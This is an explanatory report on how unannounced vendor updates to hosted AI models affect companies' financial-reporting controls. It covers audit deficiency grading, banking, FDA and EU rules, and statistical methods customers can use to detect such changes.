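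It is more reasonable to ask the vendor to publish a dated record of every change that altered replies to a fixed set of test requests, whichever layer the change affected. This is a narrower demand than an opinion on the model's accuracy. The OpenAI codes that changed more than three times a day suggest that a log of every technical change would be useless, so the vendor would have to list only the changes that altered replies. The vendor's auditor could then check the record against its actual releases, as the invoice company's auditor starts from the list of releases and looks for the tickets. The company would still have to test its own invoices, but it would know which dates to test around.

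## What do control-deficiency data show, and when would a silent update count?

IT problems play a part at more than half of the companies that report a material weakness, but the published data can't show whether a changed AI model has ever caused one. A silent update can expose a material weakness even if the company's accounts turn out to be right, because the classification depends on whether the company had a control that would have caught a material error in time.

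### What companies disclose

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) covers 3,307 annual reports from companies with financial years ending by 30 June 2025. Of these, 238 (7%) disclosed at least one material weakness. KPMG grouped the weaknesses by cause, and one group is IT, software, security and access. The last column below is calculated from KPMG's percentages.

| Study year | Reports disclosing a material weakness | Share with an IT cause | Approximate number |
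|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 139 | 31% | 43 |
| 2022 | 226 | 40% | 90 |
| 2023 | 262 | 52% | 136 |
| 2024 | 311 | 54% | 168 |
| 2025 | 238 | 58% | 138 |

The IT share rose again in 2025, but the number of companies behind it fell because fewer companies reported any weakness. KPMG attributes part of the long rise to companies including more IT systems in their assessments. In 2025, 98% of the companies that reported a weakness cited poor accounting documentation, policies or procedures, so almost every company with an IT problem also had one of these problems.

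*Navigating material weaknesses*, written by McCutcheon and Gullette for Deloitte, reports that 61% of companies that disclosed material weaknesses in the 12 months to December 2025 had a technology component in them, which is similar to KPMG's figure. Both firms took their data from the same database, Audit Analytics, so Deloitte's figure does not independently confirm KPMG's. Deloitte's "technology component" may also be a broader label than KPMG's.

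The mix of companies matters more than the gap between 58% and 61%. *SOX 404 disclosures*, from Audit Analytics' owner Ideagen, counts adverse reports, which conclude that a company's controls are ineffective. In fiscal 2025 the adverse rate was 3.8% among the SEC's largest class of companies and 37.3% among its smallest. KPMG's 7% is close to the large-company rate, so large companies probably supplied most of its 3,307 reports.

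Most of the IT problems have little to do with changed software. Among weaknesses in systems, KPMG found that the vast majority of companies had trouble managing user access, for example by giving staff inappropriate rights or being slow to remove people who had left. A vendor's model update doesn't change access rights at the customer. KPMG lists change management among the other failures but gives no separate figure for it. In the firm's poll of more than 2,900 audit and risk leaders for *Mastering IT scoping for SOX compliance* (2026), reviews of user access again came first, followed by problems with the reports that controls depend on.

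These studies also have no category for model behaviour. If the invoice company's model caused a material weakness, researchers would probably count it under IT, or perhaps under account reconciliations. KPMG quotes two disclosures that come fairly close to this case, though neither quotation mentions AI. One company lacked effective controls over monitoring its service organisations. Another had faulty automated controls in tools that import data from outside processors, and had to treat the manual controls that used the data as ineffective too.

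Many failures are missing from these counts. The PCAOB requires auditors to report significant deficiencies to the audit committee, but companies don't have to publish them, so a silent update classified as one would usually leave no public trace. Research cited by Calvin (2017) suggests that auditors also fail to discover most material weaknesses, which are more serious.

Reporting habits also affect the numbers. In *On IT Control Weaknesses in Auditors’ Reports on Internal Control*, Boritz, Hayes and Lim (2012) examined auditors' reports from 2004 to 2009 and found far fewer mentions of IT weaknesses after 2006. The drop came mainly from the four largest audit firms, and the researchers attribute it to a change in auditing standards rather than better systems. The recent rise from 31% to 58% could reflect closer attention from auditors as well as worse controls.

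### Do IT weaknesses predict errors in the accounts?

Companies with IT weaknesses have more errors in their accounts, but researchers have not shown how much of this comes from poorly controlled changes.

*SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses* (Klamm and Watson, 2009) examines 490 companies that reported material weaknesses in the first year of section 404. Companies whose weaknesses involved IT reported more material weaknesses and more misstatements than the rest. Every company in the sample already had bad controls, so the result is weak evidence about an otherwise sound company with one gap, such as the invoice company.

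*IT Does Matter*, by Kim, Richardson and Watson, reports that companies take longer to fix IT weaknesses than other kinds, and that companies with IT weaknesses are more likely to restate their accounts later, meaning they correct figures already published. This is consistent with faulty systems producing faulty accounts, but a third factor could cause both.

*The Association between IT Material Weaknesses and Earnings Management* points to one such factor, poor financial condition, which it links to material weaknesses. Its sample of 268 company-years with IT weaknesses also showed unusually large accounting adjustments that increased profit. A struggling company might neglect its systems and inflate its reported profit at the same time, in which case better software controls would not have prevented the errors.

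The evidence closest to a changed model concerns forecasts. In *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems*, Li, Peters and colleagues (2012) divided IT weaknesses into three groups: data processing integrity, access and security, and system structure and use. They compared managers' earnings forecasts with actual earnings. According to the magazine CFO, the average forecast error from 2004 to 2008 was 3.6% at companies with IT weaknesses and 1.2% at companies with no material weakness. More than half of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for company size, profitability and other influences.

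Li and colleagues found that poor forecasts were most strongly linked to weaknesses in data processing integrity, the group that would include a program giving wrong results. If the same were true of misstatements, the failures a silent update can cause would be more dangerous than the access problems that dominate the disclosures. But the study didn't test whether the pattern holds for misstatements. Boritz and colleagues found that the link between IT weaknesses and misstatements varied with the type of auditor and the period.

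None of these studies was designed to measure how often a change-management weakness leads to a misstatement, so a company grading a silent update has no published probability to use and has to reason from its own transactions.

### An alias switches in October

Suppose the invoice company calls the model through an alias. On 14 October 2026 the vendor points the alias to a newer model and publishes a release note. Nobody at the company reads the note until an engineer happens to find it on 20 November, 37 days later.

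The company averages 500 invoices a working day over the year but handles more in autumn, its busy season. By 20 November, the new model has processed about 18,500 invoices worth $37 million. The company tests the model and finds that its error rate has risen by one percentage point, so about 185 extra invoices, worth $370,000, are in the wrong accounts. The company and its auditor have set materiality at $5 million.

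The deficiency's grade depends on the error that could have happened, so it may not be minor even though $370,000 is only about 7% of $5 million. Paragraph .66 of the PCAOB's AS 2201 directs the auditor to the amounts exposed to the deficiency, including the volume expected in future periods.

The deficiency had existed since January, because the company had no control that would have caught a switch by the vendor. The vendor could have moved the alias in February, and the engineer might never have seen the note. On that view, the exposed amount is closer to the year's $250 million than to $37 million.

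| Rise in error rate | Misplaced in the 37 days | Misplaced in a full year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $0.37 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 points | $0.74 million | $5 million |
| 4 points | $1.48 million | $10 million |
| 14 points | $5.18 million | $35 million |

The error rate would have had to rise by almost 14 points to reach materiality within the 37 days. Over a full year, a two-point rise would be enough. That is plausible, since GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points on the medical exam that Chen and colleagues used.

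These figures are upper limits, because an invoice in the wrong expense account doesn't change profit, and some other errors cancel out. Newer models tend to be more accurate, so a switch may well reduce the error rate. The PCAOB notes that small misstatements are often more likely than large ones. Still, the standard requires only a reasonable possibility, which in accounting means more than a remote chance.

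The definition of a material weakness also covers interim accounts, where a timing error can be much larger than at year-end. If the model records a $1,200 annual subscription, bought on 1 June, as an immediate expense, expenses are $1,100 too high at the end of June, because only one month has been used. By 31 December they are $500 too high.

### Following the failure to the accounts

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008) gives a method for grading deficiencies in IT general controls (ITGCs). An ITGC failure affects the accounts only indirectly, so the assessor decides in order whether the failure defeated the control's purpose, whether an automated control could then go wrong unnoticed, and whether a material misstatement could follow. A deficiency is a material weakness only if there is at least a reasonable possibility of each.

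The first link is clear for the alias because the general control is meant to let only tested changes into the invoice process, and an untested model got in.

The second link depends on whether normal operations would reveal the problem. The guide gives the example of a company that fails to test a vendor's updates to its network operating system. If a bad update brought down the servers, everyone would notice, and the missing test would matter less for the accounts. The invoice model, however, would still return valid account numbers after a bad update, so nobody would have a reason to check.

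The Institute of Internal Auditors advises assessors to presume that the failure of a key control is a material weakness until someone shows otherwise. AS 2201 contains no such presumption, so an external auditor could start from a more neutral position.

The company should also find out what else uses the alias. The guide gives the example of two unrelated controls, each with a 10% chance of causing a $1 million error. The chance that both fail is 1%, but it could be much higher if the failures share a cause. If the same alias also codes employees' expense claims, one switch could damage both processes at once, so the company should grade them together.

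### Controls that lower the grade

A compensating control is a later check that can lower a deficiency's grade. The engineer's discovery doesn't count as one because nobody had the job of reading release notes.

Suppose an accountant compares every account with its budget each month and investigates differences of more than $500,000. This review would have missed the $370,000, which alone isn't a problem because a compensating control only has to catch material errors. But it could also miss a material error of $5 million spread evenly over a year. That is about $417,000 a month, so the error could pass all 12 reviews even if it were in a single account.

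Comparing year-to-date totals would solve much of this. The same error would exceed $500,000 in the second month, and the accountant would investigate. But if the error were spread evenly over 20 accounts, each would be wrong by only $250,000 at year end, and the review would still miss it.

Some reviews can catch only one type of error. For example, many companies check their list of new equipment at year end, which can reveal a repair that the model wrongly recorded as an asset. The same check can't find a new machine recorded as a repair, because that machine never appears on the list.

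The Institute of Internal Auditors lets an assessor count a compensating control only if it has proved effective, normally through testing. If the invoice company had a year-to-date review with a low enough threshold, and the auditor had tested it, the missing control over the alias would probably be a significant deficiency or less. Without such a review, it would more likely be a material weakness, though auditors could reasonably disagree because the grade depends on a judgement about how far a model's accuracy might fall.

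### "Nobody here changed anything"

Staff at the company might object that no control failed. They made no change, so they had nothing to request, test or approve, and their existing controls all worked as designed.

Even if all of that is true, under AS 2201 the lack of a control "necessary to meet the control objective" is itself a deficiency in design. The objective here is to record invoices in the right accounts, and the company had no way of knowing when the model stopped doing so. Auditors who work outside the PCAOB's rules have a similar category. The North Carolina State Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses* lists inadequate design of controls over a significant account or process.

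The objection is especially weak when the company used an alias, because it chose an identifier that the vendor could point to a different model version at any time. It is stronger when the vendor adjusts the filters on a pinned snapshot, since no customer could have prevented that. Even then, the company could have checked the model's answers, because controls can detect errors as well as prevent them.

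The staff have a point about the word "necessary". If the year-to-date review already catches any material error, whatever the cause, the company may not need a separate control over the vendor's updates. It would then have no deficiency of this kind, even though the vendor changed the model without its knowledge. The same test applies if the new model is better, because a company with no way to notice a change for the worse still has that gap.

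### Year end and the whole year

The date of the switch also matters, because the ICFR opinion assesses controls as of year end, while the opinion on the accounts covers the whole year.

Suppose that on 23 November the company pins a tested snapshot and starts checking a sample of invoices every day. By 31 December the daily check has run about 27 times. Under paragraph .53, the auditor can test the new controls. If they work and have run for long enough, the auditor doesn't have to test the old arrangement for the ICFR opinion, which could therefore be clean. The auditor would find a new monthly review harder to accept, because by year end it would have run only once or twice.

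The accounts still contain the invoices from 14 October to 20 November. For those 37 days, the auditor would probably not rely on the model's work and would check a larger sample of the 18,500 invoices directly. The company could also recode the invoices itself and correct the errors.

A switch on 21 December would reverse the results. Only eight working days would remain, with perhaps $8 million of invoices, so the error rate would have to rise by more than 60 percentage points to misstate the year's accounts by $5 million. The accounts would almost certainly be fine, but on 31 December the company would still lack a control that could catch a switch, leaving next year's $250 million of invoices exposed. Unless the company fixed the gap before year-end, the auditor could issue an adverse opinion on ICFR alongside a clean opinion on the accounts.

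The SEC's proposal to exempt more companies would remove the first of those opinions for many of them. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, writes that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would by default have no auditor's report on ICFR. KPMG's *The 404(a) opportunity* (2026) notes that even then auditors may have to test controls for the audit of the accounts, for instance when checking entries directly would not give enough evidence. The invoice company's auditor could well have to do this, since software codes 125,000 invoices a year.

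## How do banking, medical-device, pharmaceutical and EU rules treat the same change?

US bank regulators ask banks to validate and monitor their models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of changes to a medical device in advance. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change, and the EU's draft rules for medicine factories would keep models like the invoice company's out of critical work. None of these rules guarantees that a vendor will tell its customers when it updates a model.

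### US banks: validate and monitor

For fifteen years, US bank examiners worked from a single text on models. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2011 as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The text was written with statistical models in mind, such as those that estimate credit risk or price securities.

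The OCC (2011) told banks to validate material changes to a model and to review every model at least once a year. Banks also had to keep the model's code under change control, so that only approved people could alter it and a log recorded every change. RiskSpan, a firm that writes about validating vendor models, quotes the instruction to apply the same principles to purchased models as to in-house ones, though the process "may be somewhat modified".

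Like the invoice company, a bank could not put a vendor's servers under its own change control, but the 2011 text gave it other ways to notice a change. It could track how often staff overrule the model, since a high rate suggests that the model needs revising. It could also compare the model's outputs with those of an alternative model. Bank regulators call this comparison benchmarking, a term auditors use for the unrelated practice of carrying forward an old test.

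On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a looser version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring it, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance no longer includes an annual review, and how often a bank validates a model now depends on the circumstances, including how often and how much the model changes.

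The new text still covers vendors' models. The regulators accept that a bank may never see a vendor's code, data or methods. They expect the bank to learn what it can about the model's design, have someone validate the model, and keep checking that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. They don't discuss vendors that change their models without notice.

None of this applies to the invoice company's kind of model, because a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition might have excluded the invoice model even without the footnote, since it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and a ledger account number isn't obviously an estimate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the excluded tools still fall under the general risk-management expectations for banks, and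 that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the term the OCC adopted for AI after an executive order that autumn. The OCC (2026) suggests grading each use by the harm a failure could do, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. By that reasoning, a model that posts invoices without review would rank as riskier than one that suggests accounts to a clerk.

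The OCC's supervisory framework comes closer than any other US banking text to addressing silent updates. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt its validation to a system's rate of change, its varying outputs, and its reliance on "continuously updated models" from outside. It may reassess a use when a material change occurs, and its monitoring may look for rare but harmful failures as well as average performance. These steps are optional because the framework creates no requirements for banks. A bank can't reassess after a change it doesn't know about, so in practice its monitoring would have to detect silent updates.

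In September 2026 the banking agencies also proposed to replace their 2023 general guidance on outside suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that banks would remain liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking activities. The proposal isn't final, and Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) gives the new deadline for comments as 16 December.

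The looser rules don't relax financial reporting requirements. Bank regulators list errors in financial statements among the harms a bad model can cause. If a listed bank uses a hosted model to code its own supplier invoices and ignores the model guidance, its examiner won't criticise it for that, but its auditor could still find a material weakness.

### Medical devices: approve the range of change in advance

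A company generally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a medical device in the United States, and some later changes to the device need a new application. This process is slow for software that the maker wants to retrain every few months. To address this, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in April 2019. According to FDA slides, the plan's legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through a 2022 spending law.

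The current advice for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced an edition from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- The Description of Modifications sets out the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The Modification Protocol explains how the maker will develop, validate and release them. In the FDA's 2024 text, this covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
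- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and says how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the authorised plan becomes part of the device's authorisation. The maker can then carry out each covered change without a new application, while some changes outside the plan still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm King & Spalding, writing about a parallel draft for all types of device, notes that the FDA wants a plan to include only a few specific changes that the maker can verify and validate.

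A hypothetical company makes software that examines photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on new photographs once a year and release the result only if it still finds at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed set of test images. The first retrained version finds 96%, so the company releases it. The next finds 93%, so the company keeps the previous version. Extending the software to diagnose burns would fall outside the plan and probably require a new application.

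Every step here depends on the maker deciding when the software changes. The maker chooses the photographs, runs the test before release and can refuse to release. If the software sends each photograph to a hosted model, the maker can still plan for a move to a new snapshot, since it can test the snapshot before switching. But the maker can't plan for an adjustment to the vendor's image processing, because it doesn't know what the adjustment will be, and patients would get the altered answers before any test.

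The plan would not cover that change. The maker would have to work out afterwards whether the change needed a new application and, more urgently, whether the device was still safe. This is an inference from how the plans work, and the FDA has not ruled on such a case. The device maker would be responsible in any event, because the vendor of a general-purpose model doesn't become the maker of every device that uses it.

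### The EU AI Act: reassess after a substantial modification

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides responsibility between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one in its work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Coding supplier invoices isn't a high-risk use, so the rules on substantial modification wouldn't apply to the invoice company, though they would apply to a lender that uses AI to decide on customers' loans.

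Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself, without an outside body.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system is placed on the market or put into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and wrote into the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. This exemption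 resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that for most uses no regulator has approved the documentation.

Suppose a lender buys credit-scoring software from a firm that built it on a hosted model. The model vendor replaces the weights, and the software becomes markedly less accurate for applicants under 25. This could well qualify as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, because the definition doesn't depend on who made the change or whether anyone announced it. If so, the software firm, as provider, would have to reassess the system. It would first have to learn of the change, most likely through the monitoring that the Act requires of providers after a sale.

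The lender has lighter duties. It must use the system as instructed, monitor it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider and stop using the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A supplier's update doesn't by itself turn the lender into a provider. The lender becomes one if it makes a substantial modification of its own or uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants. It then has to judge each of the model vendor's updates itself, because there is no separate provider to do so.

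Unlike US financial reporting rules, the Act places some duties further up the chain. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep their documentation for downstream companies up to date. Neither rule expressly requires advance notice of every change to a filter or a server, but they give the software firm a legal reason to ask for it, which the invoice company lacks.

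The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Its duties on the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, were due on 2 August 2026, and those on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2027. During 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which together pass EU laws, both backed a delay to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should confirm these dates in the amended text before relying on the extra time. Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a vendor's update could conceivably bring an old system under the Act.

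### EU medicine factories: keep the model out of critical work

Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice rules, in force since 2011, covers computerised systems at companies that make medicines for the EU market. A manufacturer may change a system or its configuration only in a controlled way under a defined procedure. It needs formal agreements with outside suppliers and must check periodically that the system is still in a valid state. The manufacturer remains accountable to inspectors even if a supplier alters the software.

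In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11 and a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI. It took comments until October 2025. The description of Annex 22 below is based on the draft, and any adopted text could differ.

The draft covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, it allows only models that don't learn during use and that always give the same output for the same input. It also explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from critical work.

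A pinned snapshot meets the condition about learning because its weights stay fixed during use. It appears to fail the condition about varying outputs, since Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different replies to the same request. Serving the model so that identical requests always got identical replies would meet that condition, but the draft ban on language models would still apply.

The draft sets strict change control for the models it does allow. The manufacturer must evaluate any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, decide whether to test again, and fully justify any decision not to. It must also have measures to detect unauthorised changes. A camera system that rejects cracked tablets and runs on the factory's own computers could meet these requirements.

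A hosted language model could still help with non-critical work, such as drafting training material, if a qualified person checks that the output is suitable. A silent update therefore shouldn't be able to affect a batch of medicine, but that person would have to catch any problems it caused in the non-critical work.

### What could carry over to financial reporting

The table sets these answers beside the financial-audit one.

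| Rules | What counts as a change | Who must act | If the vendor changes the model unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | A material change to the model | The bank, though the guidance is not binding | The bank's own monitoring has to find it |
| FDA plan | Any modification of the device; planned ones need no new application | The device maker | The plan doesn't cover it, and the maker judges afterwards whether to apply again |
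| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The system's provider | The provider reassesses, once it finds out |
| EU medicines, 2025 draft | Any change to the model, system or process | The medicine manufacturer | Critical work should not involve such a model; elsewhere a person checks the output |
| US financial audit | Any change to the control or to what it depends on | Management, with the auditor testing | Tests spread over the year may reveal the errors |

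The banks' approach of ongoing monitoring would carry over most easily, and COSO and the audit firms already recommend something like it. The 2011 text also called for validation by people who neither built the model nor depend on it. The invoice company could do this with little effort by having someone other than the prompt's author judge the test results.

The difficulty is finding out what the right answer was. A bank that predicts loan defaults can eventually compare its predictions with the actual defaults. The invoice company gets no later evidence of whether a $2,000 pump bill was a repair or an asset, so every check requires an accountant's time and judgment.

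The FDA's plan would suit announced updates. In January the invoice company could write down which changes it expects, such as a move to the vendor's next snapshot, along with the test the new version must pass and who signs off. With 29 days' notice of a retirement, it could then spend the time testing instead of deciding how to test.

The company couldn't copy the FDA's approval, which gives a device maker a binding decision before the change. An auditor can say beforehand what evidence would probably be enough, but has to stay independent of management's decisions and gives an opinion only after the year has ended. The plan also wouldn't solve the problem of silent updates.

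The AI Act's threshold would suit financial reporting badly, because the auditor would be relying on a prediction about which changes matter. A change that looks trivial can matter a great deal, as the capital letter in GPT-4's June replies showed. The threshold would spare the company from retesting after trivial changes, and it could even revive benchmarking for hosted models, since a planned change would no longer void the baseline, but these benefits don't justify the risk. The Act's duty on suppliers to share information is worth borrowing. The PCAOB couldn't impose it, because it regulates auditors and not software vendors, so it would take new law or a good deal of bargaining power.

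Of these answers, only exclusion reliably stops a silent update from doing harm, and it does so by removing the model from the process. If a clerk takes three minutes to code an invoice, 500 invoices a day need 25 hours of work, or about three full-time clerks, who would also make mistakes and disagree about borderline bills. Financial reporting requires only reasonable assurance, so banning every method whose answers vary would hold software to a standard that people have never met.

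A partial exclusion makes more sense. The company could send every invoice above, say, $100,000 to a clerk. There would be few of them, since the average invoice is $2,000, and no update could then misplace a very large amount in one entry. The thousands of small invoices would remain exposed, so the company would still need a way to notice that the model has changed.

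## How can a customer detect a change nobody announced?

A customer can detect many silent updates by sending the hosted model the same short prompts at regular intervals and testing whether the replies have shifted. The cheapest method costs less than a dollar a year. These tests work well for detecting changes to the model as a whole, but they can miss a change that affects only certain kinds of request. They also don't show whether a change affects invoice processing.

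### Comparing samples instead of single replies

The model's answers can vary from run to run, so sending the pump invoice again once would prove little. The company has to compare two sets of replies to notice that the share of "repair" answers has fallen from 95% to 70%.

Suppose the company kept 20 replies from January, one of them "equipment", and collects 20 more in December, six of them "equipment". A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference. The company pools all 40 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and repeats this many times. About 9% of the random splits are at least as uneven as the real one, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if the p-value is below 0.05, so chance remains a plausible explanation. With 100 replies from each month, 5 of them "equipment" in January and 30 in December,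 fewer than one random split in 100,000 would be at least as uneven.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this idea into a general method for hosted models. The reference replies can come from a model's published weights or from the same service at an earlier date. If the weights are secret, a customer can only use earlier replies from the service, so the invoice company must collect them in January, when it tests the model, because it can't collect them later.

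Longer replies rarely match word for word, so the method counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If replies from different periods match less than replies from the same period, something has probably changed. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the method detected distortions such as lower-precision weights at a median rate of 77.4%, with false alarms held to 5%.

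Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than $1. The checks compared each endpoint with Meta's published model, not with the same endpoint at an earlier date, so they can detect an altered model but don't show whether it was silently updated.

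### Tracking log probabilities

At a dollar each, hourly checks on many models become expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper signal. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every option a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, for the 5 to 20 most likely options. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and a probability of 0.5 has a logprob of −0.69. A customer who can see logprobs doesn't need 100 replies to learn that the probability of "repair" has fallen from 95% to 70%.

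The method, logprob tracking, has five steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of reply, with its logprobs.
2. Repeat this several times in each of two periods, because rounding makes the figures fluctuate. If an option is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest figure on that list, since the true one can't be higher.
3. Average each option's logprob within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each option, then average those differences. The result is S.
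5. Shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one.

Written as a formula, step 4 is

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

where n is the number of different options seen in either period, and ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are the average logprobs of option i in the first and second periods. Suppose three options average −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in the first period and −0.35, −1.70 and −3.55 in the second. The differences are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.05, so S is 0.20.

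The researchers tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The alterations ranged from one step of extra training to the removal of all the weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a comparison with an altered copy as more suspicious than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

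| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. Logprob tracking's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the margins of error overlap, but their costs differ more than 2,000-fold. Logprob tracking could also reliably detect smaller changes, such as the removal of about one weight in 1,000. The algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be removed, and model equality testing needed half.

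Next, the researchers sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate for all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six, so finding none is unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft's Azure had two suspected changes on four endpoints, including one on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

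These changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no list of real ones to check them against. They asked some of the providers about earlier detections. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues set a strict threshold in the field study. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the options' probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. The example with an S of 0.20 wouldn't have counted. The count of 37 is therefore probably too low, and the sensitivity measured in the laboratory doesn't carry over to the field. A change phased in over several weeks could also go undetected, because each day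 would look much like the one before.

The method's biggest limitation is that few APIs return logprobs. In a test of every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned them. Those 164 included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, whose remaining snapshots OpenAI will retire in January 2027. The method also checks only the first token of each reply, so it could miss an update that changes the length of replies. This matters less for the invoice model, whose whole reply is an account number.

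### Stable answers behind changing codes

The lack of alarms for OpenAI seems to contradict the configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected. Both studies include the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which returned 129 different codes in spring 2026 but triggered no logprob alarms between June and December 2025.

Part of the explanation may be that the two studies covered different months. The codes may also have changed without affecting any answers. Even if the configurations do answer slightly differently, logprob tracking averages 24 replies and raises an alarm only when that average changes by a large amount. If OpenAI spreads requests over the same mix of configurations every day, individual figures will vary but the daily average will stay about the same.

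Ristea and Mavroudis thought that methods that treat a model's replies as a direct proxy for the model would fail under this much variation. The logprob study's method worked despite such variation in the field, but only by ignoring small shifts. Its result is still better evidence for an auditor than the codes, because the method measures part of the answer itself.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

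Most APIs don't return logprobs, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the reply. The method uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely.

At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt gets the same first token every time, and a slightly altered model will probably give that token too. A border input is a prompt for which the model's two highest-scoring first tokens are tied, so tiny rounding differences determine which one it returns, and the answer varies from run to run. If an update moves the two scores even slightly apart, the model starts returning the same token every time. Researchers have proved that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect with border inputs but undetectable with ordinary prompts.

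The method sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer, which it calls border inputs. It then collects 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt. The distance between the reference replies and the new ones is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's share. If the reference replies were split evenly between two tokens and the new replies are all one of those tokens, the distance is 0.5.

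On altered copies of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. A search of 131 commercial endpoints found border inputs on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thorough the search was.

They also monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. The count excludes faults that the vendor fixed sooner. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, although the two studies chose different endpoints and defined a change differently. One of the eight matches a public changelog entry. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model.

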